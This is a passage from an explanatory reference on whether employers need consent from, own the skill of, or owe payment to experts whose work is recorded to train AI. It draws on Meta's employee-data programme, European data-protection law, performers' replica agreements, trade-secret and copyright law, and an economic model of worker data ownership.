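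In June Meta made some concessions, letting employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and letting more of them apply for an exemption, for example if they handled sensitive material. According to heise online's *After protests*, Meta also said it would summarise activity instead of storing the exact words people typed, and that only a few engineers could see the raw data. Later that month an internal security notice revealed that employee data in 45,000 database tables had been open to anyone in the company. The data included private conversations and performance data, according to WIRED. Meta said it had no sign that employees had improperly accessed any of it.

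Meta then suspended the programme. By mid-September more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The programme was still suspended at that point, but not cancelled, the same article reports. Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. The company has not explained how it used the data it had already collected, or whether it trained any models on that data.

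MCI clearly failed the refusal test. Its software asked for consent, and heise online reports that some employees repeatedly ignored the request, but employees were not allowed to decline, so the request only notified them. Meta did somewhat better at limiting the purpose, because it ruled out performance reviews, but "training models" still covers both a tool that fills in forms and an agent that replaces the person who used to fill them in.

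The programme also failed the withdrawal test. Meta told staff that it would "dissociate" the data from their identities. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it meant that Meta could not look up or delete the records of an employee who changed her mind. An optional programme would pass the refusal test only if managers at a company that is cutting jobs didn't learn, or didn't care, who had declined.

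Meta was unusual in how much it recorded and in stating its purpose, but many employers offer no opt-out. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites the survey's finding that 75 percent of US firms collect data on their workers through surveillance tools, and that 90 percent of those firms give workers no way to opt out. Together these figures imply that about two-thirds of US firms collect such data without an opt-out.

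The OECD asked about monitoring in general, including logging when people start work, so the figure doesn't show how many firms train AI on the data they collect. Managers may also not know every exemption their firm allows. But a firm that already holds years of recordings can later decide to train AI on them, and its employees will have had no earlier chance to opt out.

### Why do European authorities doubt consent given to an employer?

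Meta did not install the software in Europe, where Platformer thought privacy law and worker protections would have prevented it. Asking European staff for consent would probably not have solved the problem. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, considers it unlikely that employees can refuse their employer without fearing harm. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent* conclude that consent should not be the legal basis for most handling of staff data.

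The Board does allow exceptions. In its example, a crew is due to film in an office, and the employer asks staff whether they mind appearing in the background. Those who do mind get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming. The consent is valid because employees can refuse without being worse off and the employer has arranged an alternative in advance. The water company could likewise let engineers who don't want a camera keep writing fault reports. Under German law, an employee's consent is also more likely to count as free if she gains something from it, so paying for the recordings could help make the consent valid as well as fair.

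The Board's warning concerns "current or future employees", so it does not cover a retired engineer. The reason behind it also mostly disappears once he no longer depends on the company for his wages. The warning still applies fully to an engineer with six weeks left in the job, even though she may feel freer than her colleagues.

An employer that cannot rely on consent needs another legal ground. One is necessity for a contract, which covers holding an employee's bank details to pay her. It would be hard to argue that employing a pump engineer requires training a model on her data. The more promising ground is legitimate interests. The employer has to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and check that the employee's interests and rights don't outweigh it.

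The water company has an obvious interest in keeping its pumps running. It would find it harder to show that recording its experts is necessary, because interviews with volunteers, or old repair reports with the names removed, might work nearly as well. The balance between the company's interest and the experts' would depend on how much it records. Twenty conversations about faults are much easier to defend than a screenshot every few minutes. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interests could in principle support the development of an AI model, and it gave weight to what people could reasonably expect when they handed over their data.

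Relying on legitimate interests can leave the expert with less say than a flawed request for consent would. The company doesn't need her consent, only to inform her, and although she may object, it can continue if it shows compelling grounds that override her objection. It may not, however, ask for consent while relying on another legal basis. In 2019 the Greek data protection authority fined the local arm of the accountancy firm PwC €150,000 for giving its employees the false impression that it was relying on their consent.

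Data-protection law also covers the person more than the skill. A film of an engineer is personal data, but a rule she states in it, such as "check the suction strainer before dismantling the pump", probably stops being personal data once nobody can link it to her. The GDPR does not cover dead people, who may include some of the experts in a company's forty years of archives.

### Reusing old recordings

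Companies that want to capture retired experts' skill will often start with material already in their archives. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company that collected personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. To judge compatibility, the company considers how closely the purposes are connected, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards apply. If the company originally relied on consent, it generally has to ask for consent again.

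Suppose a water company filmed an engineer in 2011 to teach apprentices. Adding the film to a searchable library for today's apprentices is close to the original purpose. Training a model on the film and selling the model to other water companies is far from that purpose, and the engineer could hardly have expected it then. Using the film to build a diagnostic assistant for the company's own staff falls between the two, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the engineer's consent covers it.

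Call-centre recordings raise the same question on a much larger scale. Customer-service workers have long known that their employers record calls for quality assurance, and Cullen and colleagues write that AI firms now often request the recordings of a company's top performers. Teaching a machine to do a worker's job is a different purpose from checking whether she was polite to a customer, even though the same recording can be used for both.

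Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, made this argument about Meta to Reuters. She said that employees abroad wrote their messages to do their jobs, and that feeding those messages into an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. Meta told its Irish regulator that European employees' data did not fall "within the primary purpose of the tool". NOYB campaigns against companies like Meta, so this is one side's reading, but Meta's answer doesn't really address it, because purpose limitation applies to what a company does with the messages, whether or not it set out to get them.

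### What do people agree to when they know?

Two experiments suggest that the first and third tests change what people decide. Cullen and colleagues ran one on Prolific, a website where people earn money by answering surveys. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises the March 2026 version, which had 971 participants. Half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI systems on records of what workers do, including the participants' own survey answers. The other half watched a similar video without this explanation. The researchers then offered everyone a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data. Forty-one percent of those who had seen the explanation refused, compared with 25 percent of the others.

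75 percent of the uninformed group took the money, compared with 59 percent of the informed group. If the groups were otherwise alike, about one in five of the uninformed people who accepted did so only because they hadn't seen the other video.

Selling some survey answers for ten dollars is very different from selling a career's worth of judgement. People on Prolific also have a particular reason to worry about a machine that answers surveys, since it could take their side income. Cullen and colleagues explain the refusals mainly by workers' fear of weakening their future bargaining position, which a later section covers. Retirees have less reason for that fear, so fewer than 41 percent of them might refuse, but nobody seems to have tested this.

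Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, examined whether experts' consent depends on who would reuse their skill. They gave 61 full-time professionals a simulated task from their own line of work. Managers, for example, had to rate an employee whose poor year was partly due to the manager's own staffing decisions. Participants wrote down what they would do, explained why, and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. Software turned these responses into a draft agent skill, which participants could correct. Some then decided whether AI systems could reuse the material, and the rest decided whether human professionals could.

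In the AI group, 23 of 30 people agreed (76.7 percent), compared with 30 of 31 in the human group (96.8 percent). The gap is wide but depends on eight refusals, seven of them in the AI group. If one of those seven had agreed, the difference would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Results were broadly the same when participants made a similar choice about a repository that the researchers presented as real, which is some reassurance that they weren't merely playing along with a scenario.

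A form with one box for permission "to share your knowledge with the organisation" can't record whether people accept AI use, which material they would release, or what concerns they have. Perhaps a fifth of the people giving that permission would let a colleague use the material but not an AI system. Those who did allow AI reuse released their conversations with coworkers less often than their finished work or written reasoning, and several worried about sensitive information or about a system misreading the context.

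Song and colleagues also asked what would make people more willing to contribute. Participants in the AI group expected credit and continued control, such as being able to correct, restrict or withdraw their material, to increase their willingness more than those in the human group did. Some wanted their name on the skill, though others wanted to stay anonymous.

Both experiments recruited people online, and Song's used simulated work. Song's participants averaged 34.7 years old, so probably few or none were near retirement. An older engineer might worry less than they did about a machine replacing her, and more about it misusing what she taught it. The experiments are better evidence that information and the choice of user affect consent than of how many retiring experts would consent.

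### The performers' union and digital replicas

Film actors have negotiated rules for specific consent. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. Under the agreement that ended the strike, a producer can make a replica with an actor's help only if the actor clearly consents by separately signing or initialling the consent clause. The producer must also give a reasonably specific description of the replica's intended use.

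If the producer uses the replica for scenes in the same film, it pays the actor for the days those scenes would have taken in person. To use the replica in another film, the producer must get new consent and negotiate pay again. Consent continues after the actor's death unless the actor limited it. If the actor never consented, the producer must ask the estate's representative or the union for consent. The agreement that set these terms ran until mid-2026, so later terms may differ in detail.

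The union's 2025 agreement with video-game companies added a right for performers to suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. California has written part of the approach into law. Since 2025, a contract clause that lets a replica replace work the performer would have done in person has been unenforceable there if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it.

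Under rules like these, the water company would give the engineer a separate consent form to sign instead of relying on a line in the staff handbook. The form would cover one assistant for one group of users. A second product would require another signature and another fee. She could also name someone to decide on her behalf after her death. The company could do all this in an afternoon, without new technology.

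The comparison is limited because an actor's replica, like the video editor's cloned voice, is easier to recognise than an engineer's way of diagnosing a pump. A film also gets finished, so a producer can count scenes and days. An assistant may answer questions for years, and its owner could struggle to tell which answers came from the engineer. SAG-AFTRA also has staff to check that producers comply, but a lone retiree does not.

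The 2023 rules control replicas of particular actors, but they do not give performers a general veto over training AI on recorded performances. Such training is closer than making replicas to what happens to an engineer's films. Some members opposed the deal because they thought producers could hire the actors who agreed to scanning. An actor offered specific terms knows exactly what she is agreeing to, but she doesn't find it easier to refuse because of them.

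### Doesn't a wage already buy permission?

An employer could reply that it doesn't need fresh consent because it has already paid for the work. An engineer who writes a fault report on company time expects colleagues to read it after she leaves, and new technicians can learn from it without asking her. Employers have long kept and reused what their staff produce, and a company could hardly function if it needed a new agreement for every old email. Some of what the engineer knows also came from training that the company paid for.

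This argument is strong when ordinary records are used in ordinary ways. If the water company lets its technicians search old fault reports with an AI system, the reports still serve the purpose the engineer wrote them for. The argument is even stronger for the trademark lawyer, who knowingly took a job making training material.

An expert's consent weakens as the use of their skill moves away from what both sides could have foreseen. An engineer who started in 1994 agreed to a wage for mending pumps and writing up what she had done. She can't have agreed to a system that does the diagnosis without her, because neither she nor her employer knew it was coming, and her wage didn't cover it. Filming her hands or recording her screen all day is even further from what she agreed to, since the purpose is to capture how she works and her finished work is almost incidental.

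Workers seem less sure of the employer's argument once they know about AI training. In the 2025 draft of *Labor as Capital*, which reports on 1,039 participants, people who had seen an explanatory video were less likely to agree that employers automatically own work products because they pay wages. These opinions can't settle what employers are entitled to, but they are evidence against the claim that everyone already understands employment this way.

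Even if the employer's reply succeeds, it shows only that the employer may not need the expert's consent, not that the expert gave it. European law separates the two by requiring an employer that relies on legitimate interests to say so, inform its staff and hear objections. An American employer could do the same voluntarily, and has a practical reason to. Ekelhart and colleagues cite research finding that workers begin to withhold what they know when they expect someone to reuse it against them. A company that compels an engineer to wear a camera will still struggle to make her explain what she is thinking.

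## Who owns captured skill under present law?

The rules on ownership are separate from those on consent, so an employer may own a recording it made without an engineer's valid consent, and an engineer who consented to everything may still own part of the recording. Most of these ownership rules are older than computers. Judges and lawmakers have assigned rights in the things that carry tacit skill, such as documents, secrets, inventions, voices and personal data, but not in the skill itself. A single interview can therefore come under several bodies of law that lead to different results.

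### General skill and trade secrets

Under the oldest of these rules, a worker who changes jobs may take her general skill, knowledge and experience with her, but not the employer's trade secrets, which are valuable information that the employer keeps confidential. *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* (Hrdy, 2019) reports that courts in all fifty American states accept this rule. The European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive makes a similar distinction, protecting employees' use of skills "honestly acquired" in their normal work.

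A leading American case is *SI Handling Systems v. Heisley*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1985 (available on Justia). SI made CARTRAC, a system that moves materials around a factory in cars on a track. Several of its engineers left to build a rival system, and SI asked for an injunction. The trial court ruled that SI owned the engineers' "know-how", their knowledge of how to make such a system work, because they had gained it through trial and error at SI's expense.

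The appeals court disagreed. It understood this know-how as the ability to solve new problems and the experience needed to avoid old mistakes, and held that SI could claim neither once the engineers had left. But it found that eight other kinds of information probably were trade secrets, including a method of testing drive tubes and a book of formulae that an engineer at a partner company had based partly on experiments. Discussing an earlier case, the judges explained that the law had protected "the compiled products of that ability and experience", recorded for repeated use, and not the ability itself.

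The distinction between an engineer's ability, which her employer cannot claim, and a compiled product, which her employer can protect, was easier to apply when the ability had no recorded form. Suppose an interviewer gets an engineer to explain how she tells a worn bearing from a misaligned shaft. The transcript is a compiled product made from her ability.

While still employed at SI, the engineers had also worked out a feature that General Motors wanted, but they kept it to themselves. Their contracts gave SI the rights to it, but the court doubted that information "never revealed to SI" could be SI's trade secret. By the same reasoning, what a retiring engineer has never told anyone is probably not her employer's trade secret, but it may become one if she reveals it in an exit interview.

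Bombard and Santeusanio (2018), in *Distinguishing Employees’ “General Skill or Knowledge” From Protectable Trade Secrets*, identify four factors that Massachusetts courts commonly weigh:

- how much expertise the employee had before taking the job
- whether she helped to develop the supposed secret
- whether it was in use or still only a concept
- whether she took documents or relied on memory

Prior expertise counts against an engineer who has spent 31 years at one firm, because she learned most of her trade there, but having developed the method herself counts in her favour. Before any interviews, the other two factors probably favour her too, because her method is a habit that she carries in her head. Once the firm has a working assistant, the method is plainly in use, and if she keeps copies of her own transcripts as a memento, she has also taken documents. These changes weaken her legal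 position even though her knowledge is the same. Relying on memory isn't a complete defence, since the state's highest court has held that remembered information can still be confidential.

Hrdy argues that many courts don't apply the general-skill rule properly. They ask only whether outsiders know the information, or whether the employee knew it before she took the job. Under either test, a diagnostic method that an engineer developed at work doesn't count as general skill, even if she could hardly practise her profession without it.

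The rule also gives her only a defence, which lets her go on working after she leaves. It doesn't entitle her to stop her old employer using a copy of her skill, or to a share of the money made from that copy, so it does almost nothing for an engineer who is retiring.

### Copyright

In the United States and Britain, an employer owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their jobs. American lawyers call this work made for hire and treat the employer as the author. A pump company therefore owns an engineer's fault reports as soon as she types them, and normally owes her nothing more if it finds a new use for them twenty years later.

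Contractors start from a better position than employees. Rättzén (2025), in *Bridging the Workers’ Data Value Gap in the Age of Corporate Automation*, explains that British contractors own what they make unless they assign it. In the United States, a client can own commissioned work as work made for hire only if it falls into one of a few categories, such as films and compilations, and there is a signed agreement. Most contractors sign their rights away anyway, including the specialists who train AI.

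Continental European countries differ on whether the employee or the employer owns the copyright in what an employee writes. A German employee remains the author of her reports, and her employer gets rights to use them. France, Belgium and Sweden also presume that the employee owns the copyright, while Spain, the Netherlands, Poland and Hungary presume that the employer does. For computer programs, an EU-wide rule gives the employer all the economic rights. But Rättzén thinks these defaults matter little in practice, because employment contracts routinely assign the copyright.

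Copyright doesn't protect the skill either. It covers the wording of an explanation, but not the facts or the method in it. If an engineer tells an interviewer to listen for a rattle as the pump slows down, whoever owns the copyright in her sentence can't use it to stop others from listening for the rattle. This helps her if she wants to keep working, but it also means that an expert who owns the copyright can't use it to stop a company from restating her advice in new words. It is less clear whether the company may first copy her transcripts into a training set, and Ekelhart and colleagues regard the copyright questions about AI training as unsettled.

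EU law also lets authors claim more money if a work earns far more than they received for it, a right lawyers call the best-seller rule. Rättzén considers this the one important exception in a body of law that otherwise does too little for workers whose output trains AI. To use it, an engineer would have to show how much of an AI assistant's income came from her transcripts rather than from the software, the manuals and everyone else's reports. The rule doesn't cover computer programs, so a colleague who had written the same diagnostic steps as code couldn't claim under it.

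### Inventions

Tacit skill rarely counts as an invention. A patent applicant has to describe the invention well enough for another specialist to make it work, and an engineer can't do that for a skill she can't explain. But twenty interviews might easily turn up a new way to test a seal, and then it matters who owns that method.

American courts traditionally let employees keep what they invented, as the lawyer Charles Tait Graves explains. The main exception was employees hired to invent that kind of thing. If any other employee invented something using the employer's time or equipment, the employee owned it and the employer received a "shop right", a permanent, royalty-free licence to use it.

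Contracts have largely reversed this. Most now assign inventions to the employer in advance, and many cover trade secrets too. Eight states limit these contracts, but only loosely. In California, an employer can still claim an invention by contract on any of six grounds, including that it relates to the employer's current business. Nevada gives the employer ownership of inventions and trade secrets that relate directly to the employee's work, even without an assignment contract.

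Graves points out that these contracts can conflict with copyright. An engineer might spend her last winter of employment writing a troubleshooting handbook at home, because she wants to work as a consultant. Under the work-made-for-hire rules, a court would ask what the company hired her to do and why she wrote the book, and she might well win. Under her invention contract, it would ask only whether the handbook relates to the company's business, which it does. Graves argues that her copyright should prevail, because an owner who may publish a book can't also be bound to keep it secret. He relies on a 1994 appeals court decision, but his main example is someone whose new venture has little to do with the employer's business, so the engineer's handbook is a harder case.

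Germany requires employers to pay. Under its Employee Inventions Act, an employer can claim an invention that an employee made through the job, but must give the employee reasonable compensation. Official guidelines, which don't bind the courts, calculate it as

compensation = value of the invention × the employee's share.

An employee's share of the income from her invention depends on who set the problem, how she solved it and what position she held. If a patented seal test brought in €100,000 in licence fees after costs and her share was 15 percent, the company would owe her €15,000. She keeps her right to the money after she retires.

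The Act also provides rewards for unpatented technical improvements that give the employer an advantage similar to a patent's. An engineer could argue that a confidential assistant built on her methods gives her employer such an advantage, since competitors can't copy it. No court appears to have considered this argument, and it would cover only the specific improvements she proposed, not her general judgement about pumps.

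### Name, voice and likeness

Most American states let people control the commercial use of their name and likeness, and often their voice. In 1992, a federal appeals court allowed the game-show hostess Vanna White to sue Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown beside a board like the one on her show. The robot did not have her name or face, but viewers knew it represented her.

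Chen (2026), in *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, concludes that the right of publicity rarely reaches ordinary working identity. Viewers wouldn't recognise an engineer from the order in which she checks a pump. An engineer named Margaret would have a good claim if her company sold its assistant as "Ask Margaret" and gave it her voice, but probably none if it sold the same advice as "PumpAssist". A cautious company will therefore leave her name off, which also deprives her of credit she may have wanted.

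People whose manner is part of the product have stronger claims. Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, describe an agent skill that appeared online shortly after the death of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known Chinese adviser on university admissions. Its creator used Zhang's books and interviews to make it answer questions in his voice. Few retiring technicians have a public persona to copy.

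German law protects a person's image and voice whether or not the person is famous. In 2025 a Berlin court ruled for a voice actor after a YouTube channel used an AI imitation of his voice. But protection can be weaker for someone who has consented. Germany's Federal Labour Court held in 2015 that an employee's written consent to appear in a company film did not lapse when he left, and that he needed a good reason to withdraw it. That decision predates the GDPR's right to withdraw consent. Neither ruling covers a system that imitates only someone's judgement.

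### Copying and erasing personal data

The GDPR gives a retired expert rights that don't depend on who owns the recordings. She can ask her old employer for a copy of her personal data, including films and transcripts in which she is identifiable. This may be her most useful right if she has forgotten what she recorded years ago. The company may withhold parts that would reveal trade secrets or other people's information, but that isn't a reason to refuse the whole request.

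A separate right, data portability, lets an expert receive her data in a machine-readable form and have it sent to another company. In principle, she could take her recorded answers to a competitor. The right covers data that she provided, either directly or through being observed, but not a profile or set of rules that the company derived from it. It applies only if the company relied on her consent or a contract with her to process the data, and not if it relied on its legitimate interests.

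Her right to erasure also depends on the legal ground. If she withdraws her consent, the company must delete her data unless it has another lawful basis for keeping it. Rättzén notes that the company can look for such a basis or anonymize the data, which takes it outside the GDPR. Anonymized transcripts would still contain nearly everything the company wanted.

The GDPR may have more force against a model that a company trained unlawfully. In its December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that a national authority could order a company to erase an unlawfully developed model if lesser measures weren't enough. Erasure would be a drastic response to twenty interviews, and an authority would probably look for a smaller remedy first. But the possibility gives a company a reason to settle with an engineer who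 complains.

American workers mostly lack these rights. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2026) reports that all but one of 19 recent state data-protection laws exclude workers. California's privacy law covers employees, so a retired engineer in San Diego can make requests that one in Pittsburgh can't.

### One engineer in Pennsylvania and in Germany

Suppose a pump manufacturer asks an engineer with 31 years' service to record twenty interviews during paid hours in her last two months on the job. Her contract has ordinary clauses on confidentiality and inventions but doesn't mention AI. The firm uses the transcripts to build a diagnostic assistant that doesn't use her name or voice. Two years later, it licenses the assistant to a competitor.

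If the firm instead phones her a year after she retires, and she records the same twenty interviews in her kitchen with no contract and no fee, the likely results are as follows.

| | Recorded before retirement | Recorded after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| **Pennsylvania:** copyright in her answers | The firm | Probably the engineer |
| **Pennsylvania:** licence to the competitor | Needs no permission from her | Needs permission to copy her words, but probably not to use her methods |
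| **Pennsylvania:** payment | Only her wages | Uncertain, but she has a better claim than before |
| **Germany:** copyright in her answers | The engineer, with rights of use for the firm | The engineer |
| **Germany:** licence to the competitor | Depends on her contract and the purpose of her job | Probably needs her permission if it copies her words |
| **Germany:** payment | Perhaps a further share | Reasonable payment for the use of her words |

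The Pennsylvania firm has a strong position if its employee records the interviews before she retires. *How Can A Departing Employee Misappropriate Their Own Creative Outputs?* (Murphy, 2021) quotes an influential summary of American law, under which an employer owns valuable information that results from assigned duties, even when it comes from "the employee's personal knowledge or skill". Recording interviews for a manager in paid hours is fairly clearly an assigned duty. Murphy thinks the law should change so that employees' own creative work counts as part of the general knowledge they can take with them.

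Licensing the assistant to a competitor wouldn't end its secrecy if the competitor had to keep it confidential. That competitor could then use the engineer's methods with the firm's permission, while she risked a lawsuit for using the more specific ones at another competitor. Under *SI Handling*, she would have a good defence for using her problem-solving ability and her knowledge of past mistakes, but a poor one for using a table of vibration limits that she had dictated in an interview.

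Rättzén doubts that general contract law would help the expert. The expert could argue that the bargain was unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce, but clauses that assign intellectual property are common and judges rarely strike them down. She could also claim unjust enrichment, because the firm gained unfairly at her expense. The firm would answer that it had paid the agreed wage for the work, and would probably win.

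If an expert records her answers after she retires, the firm is no longer her employer, so the answers are not work made for hire. The US Copyright Office generally assumes that an interviewer and an interviewee each own their own words unless they have agreed otherwise, though at least one court has doubted that spontaneous answers qualify for copyright. A transfer of copyright needs a signed document, which the firm doesn't have. A court would probably find that she had given the firm an unwritten licence for the use they both expected, such as training its own staff. The firm couldn't normally pass that licence on to a competitor.

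The law protects her methods less than her words. Anything confidential that she learned at the firm remains the firm's secret after she retires. If she worked something out later, it could be her own trade secret, but she told the firm about it without asking anyone to keep it confidential. If the assistant rephrases her advice, she may be unable to stop the licence even if she owns the copyright in all twenty interviews.

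An unjust enrichment claim is more promising if the expert gave the interviews after she retired, because the firm can't argue that her wage already paid for them. The firm could still argue that the interviews were a gift. It would help her considerably if a manager had sent her a message hinting at a paid consultancy.

The German firm has less freedom even if she records the interviews as an employee. When a German contract doesn't list the permitted uses of a work, courts determine them from the contract's purpose. Building an assistant for the firm's own technicians fits the purpose of employing a pump engineer, but selling her explanations to a rival manufacturer may not. If her contract clearly granted every use, she could still invoke the best-seller rule, but only if her answers were original enough for copyright, which plain technical statements often aren't.

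If the expert records the interviews after she retires, no employment contract gives the firm broader rights. German law also entitles an author to reasonable payment when the parties haven't set a price, so she may still be owed payment. Her GDPR rights are the same whether she records the interviews before or after she retires.

Chen calls the law's treatment of employees a "rights mirage", an appearance of protection without meaningful control. This fits the engineer still employed in Pennsylvania, but it is too pessimistic for the German retiree, who could probably make the firm negotiate. However, a firm that noticed the problem could ask either of them to sign a one-page assignment of rights before the first interview, which would remove much of the difference between them. An engineer who can wait is better off giving the interviews as a consultant after she retires, and reading any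 assignment carefully before she signs it.

### The case for the firm and the case for the workers

In *AI is Raising the Stakes on Intellectual Capital and IP Rights*, the business scholar David Teece welcomes what happened in Pennsylvania. Firms have always depended on judgement that employees could take to a competitor. Teece argued in April 2026 that AI lets a firm turn human capital, which it can't own, into structural capital, which firms "absolutely do own". The firm then depends less on particular people and can give every employee access to the judgement of the best. Teece advises firms to list their tacit knowledge, record what they can and protect it before competitors do the same.

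The firm can also argue that it paid for the lessons. When the engineer misjudged a seal in 1998, her employer replaced the pump and compensated the customer, and she learned to look more closely. A Pennsylvania court, in a passage later quoted in *SI Handling*, warned that businesses couldn't afford to subsidise research if departing staff could hand the results to competitors, and that they would also tell their employees less.

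This is a good argument for letting the firm keep and use the recordings, but a weaker one for saying that the firm owns the skill. Teece raises the hardest questions without answering them: who owns knowledge that a firm extracts from employees who developed their skills elsewhere, and how to balance capture against employees' right to use their general skill. He also warns that firms that merely extract knowledge will meet resistance and may record only superficial knowledge.

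The passage the judges quoted also contains the workers' best reply, which is that restrictions on former employees burden those who have learned the most, because their expertise ties them to the old firm. Capture makes this worse because the former employer can now sell the expertise as well as restrict its use.

Kim and Leavitt (2026) argue in *Data Rights for Workers* that workers need collective rights over their data. Employers build data-driven management systems for a whole workforce, so a record of one person's work affects the other workers too. Most data-protection law instead treats a worker like a consumer who can switch to another business. According to The Regulatory Review, Kim and Leavitt don't think workers should always be able to delete their records, because employers need complete personnel files. Removing names doesn't protect workers enough, since an employer can use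 anonymous, combined data against the group, for example to detect union organising.

They would give workers' representatives access to the data and a say in how employers use it. They don't offer a detailed model, but point to Germany, where employers must consult workers about planned technological changes. Their main concern is software that manages people, including Amazon's tracking of warehouse staff, so applying their argument to captured skill extends it. The argument fits best where no one could separate out an individual's share, as with a tool trained on forty support workers' corrections. Ajunwa (2025), in *AI and Captured Capital*, also argues for workers' claims on such data and suggests ways to pay them, which the next section covers.

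Rights that workers hold as a group could easily fail to protect an expert who has already left. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that retirees are not employees for the purposes of collective bargaining, so an employer has no general duty to bargain with a union over their benefits. A union could still negotiate terms for interviews held before its members retire, but it would have less power over a telephone call made a year after they retire.

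### Skill that many people produced

The engineer did not develop her skill alone, and both sides have to account for that. Ekelhart et al. argue that colleagues, clients and the organisation all shape a worker's judgement, so no simple claim of individual ownership holds. If a fitter who retired in 2003 taught the engineer to listen for the rattle, it is hard to see why she should receive all the money for that skill.

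Existing law tends to give the whole asset to whoever made the record, or to the firm that employed them, rather than divide it among everyone who contributed. A fitter who explains his skill to an interviewer has no copyright in her record of the interview, because he supplied an idea and none of the words. He has no trade secret either, because he told her freely. This outcome is convenient for the firm, but it doesn't show that the firm contributed the most.

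Joint production can also limit the firm's claim. Suppose the engineer brought her method for testing seals from a previous employer, and learned about one unusual failure from a customer who described it in confidence. The firm doesn't own either of these just because she mentioned them in an interview. If it licenses the assistant to a competitor, it may disclose the customer's secret. Before selling captured skill, a careful firm would have to ask the expert where each part came from, which is much easier while she still works there.

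### Questions that no court has settled

No court appears to have decided whether an employer that records an expert's general skill can later claim that skill as a trade secret and sue her for using it. *SI Handling* suggests that she keeps the ability even if the firm has written it down. But that case involved engineers whose problem-solving had not been recorded, and a firm could argue that its AI assistant deserves at least the same protection as a formula book. The expert's case should be stronger if she had the ability before the firm interviewed her to record it and needs it to practise her profession.

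Courts have also not decided when a copy of someone's judgement becomes more than a work product. Andrew Bratt, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, asks whether a former employee could object that a digital twin exploits her professional persona, and advises employers to settle the matter in contracts before a dispute arises. Qian and Yu argue that employers don't acquire an employee's personal tacit knowledge by paying a wage, and that such knowledge falls between data-protection law and intellectual property law. It is also unsettled who owns the new answers an AI assistant produces. Wolters Kluwer's *Who Owns Outputs Generated with AI Twins?* finds that different theories of copyright support different owners, or none.

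The first ruling on these questions may well come from a firm suing a 45-year-old who has moved to a competitor and is solving the same problems there. The firm has more reason to bring that case than the retired engineer has to sue, since the engineer would first have to learn that the licence existed and then pay a lawyer to pursue a share that nobody can calculate.

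## Who gains under different rules of ownership and pay?

Economists can calculate the retired engineer's share only for a hypothetical firm. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen and colleagues use a mathematical model to compare what workers and their employer earn when the firm owns the records of their work, when each worker owns her own records, and when the workers own all the records together. The results depend mainly on what the firm could still do if a worker left.

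### The two-period model

The model has one firm, several workers and two periods, which stand for the present and the future. In each period, the firm agrees a wage with each worker, who then decides how much of her knowledge to put into the job. The firm can't tie her wage to what she reveals, because it doesn't know what she knows. Neither side can fix the second-period wage in advance, so they bargain again.

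Each worker has a skill, θ (theta), which is the most she can produce in one period. Between the periods, the firm trains an AI system on records of the first period's work. The system's quality, α (alpha), is how much it can produce in one job, either alone or through an unskilled person who follows its advice. Cullen and colleagues assume that records are substitutes, so each one improves the AI less if the firm already has the others.

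The last number, γ (gamma), is a worker's bargaining share: the fraction she keeps of whatever her agreement with the firm adds. Without AI, an empty job produces nothing, so employing her adds θ and her wage is γθ. If the firm owns the AI, an empty job still produces α, and her wage becomes

second-period wage = γ · max(θ − α, 0).

Suppose an expert's skill produces 100 for her firm, and she is paid half of what the firm would lose if she left. Without AI, she earns 50. If an AI can produce 80 without her, the firm would lose only 20, so she earns 10, even though she is as skilled as before and still has her job.

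A worker who expects this has a reason to hold back in the first period, for example by not documenting her methods or discussing them only on a private channel. Cullen and colleagues explain the refusals in their experiment this way, and some of Song and colleagues' participants also worried about being replaced. But holding back takes effort, and it achieves less once colleagues have taught the AI most of what it needs.

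In the most extreme case, workers face no penalty for holding back their skill, and they all hold back completely. The firm then produces nothing in the first period and the AI learns nothing, which leaves the firm and all the workers worse off than if AI didn't exist. A real worker couldn't hide everything and keep her job, but a milder version of the problem could still make it worthwhile for a firm to promise not to train AI on its workers' records.

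Individual data ownership removes a worker's reason to hold back, because she can refuse to let the firm use her record or charge for it, and a fuller record earns her at least as much as a less complete one. But she can charge only for what her record adds, which is little if a colleague's record would do almost as well. Her sale also helps the firm manage without her colleagues, which lowers their wages, and she has no reason to take that loss into account. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites research that found a similar effect in markets for personal data, where one person's disclosure reduces the price that others can get.

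Under collective data ownership, the workers bargain together over both wages and records. If the talks fail, the firm loses all the workers and all their records, so it can't use one worker's record against another. Cullen and colleagues show that the workers then earn more in total than they would without AI, provided the AI raises output. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports the same conclusion from the March 2026 version of the paper.

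### A veteran and two juniors

This example applies the model to figures invented for this reference. A firm employs a veteran with a skill of 100 and two juniors with a skill of 50 each. Each worker has a bargaining share of one half. The AI is 80 percent as good as the best contribution it learned from, and everyone contributed fully in the first period, so α is 80. Second-period pay is then as follows.

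| | Veteran | Junior | Junior | Firm | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 200 |
| Firm owns the AI | 10 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 260 |
| Individual ownership | 60 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 260 |
| Collective ownership | 130 shared by all three workers | | | 130 | 260 |

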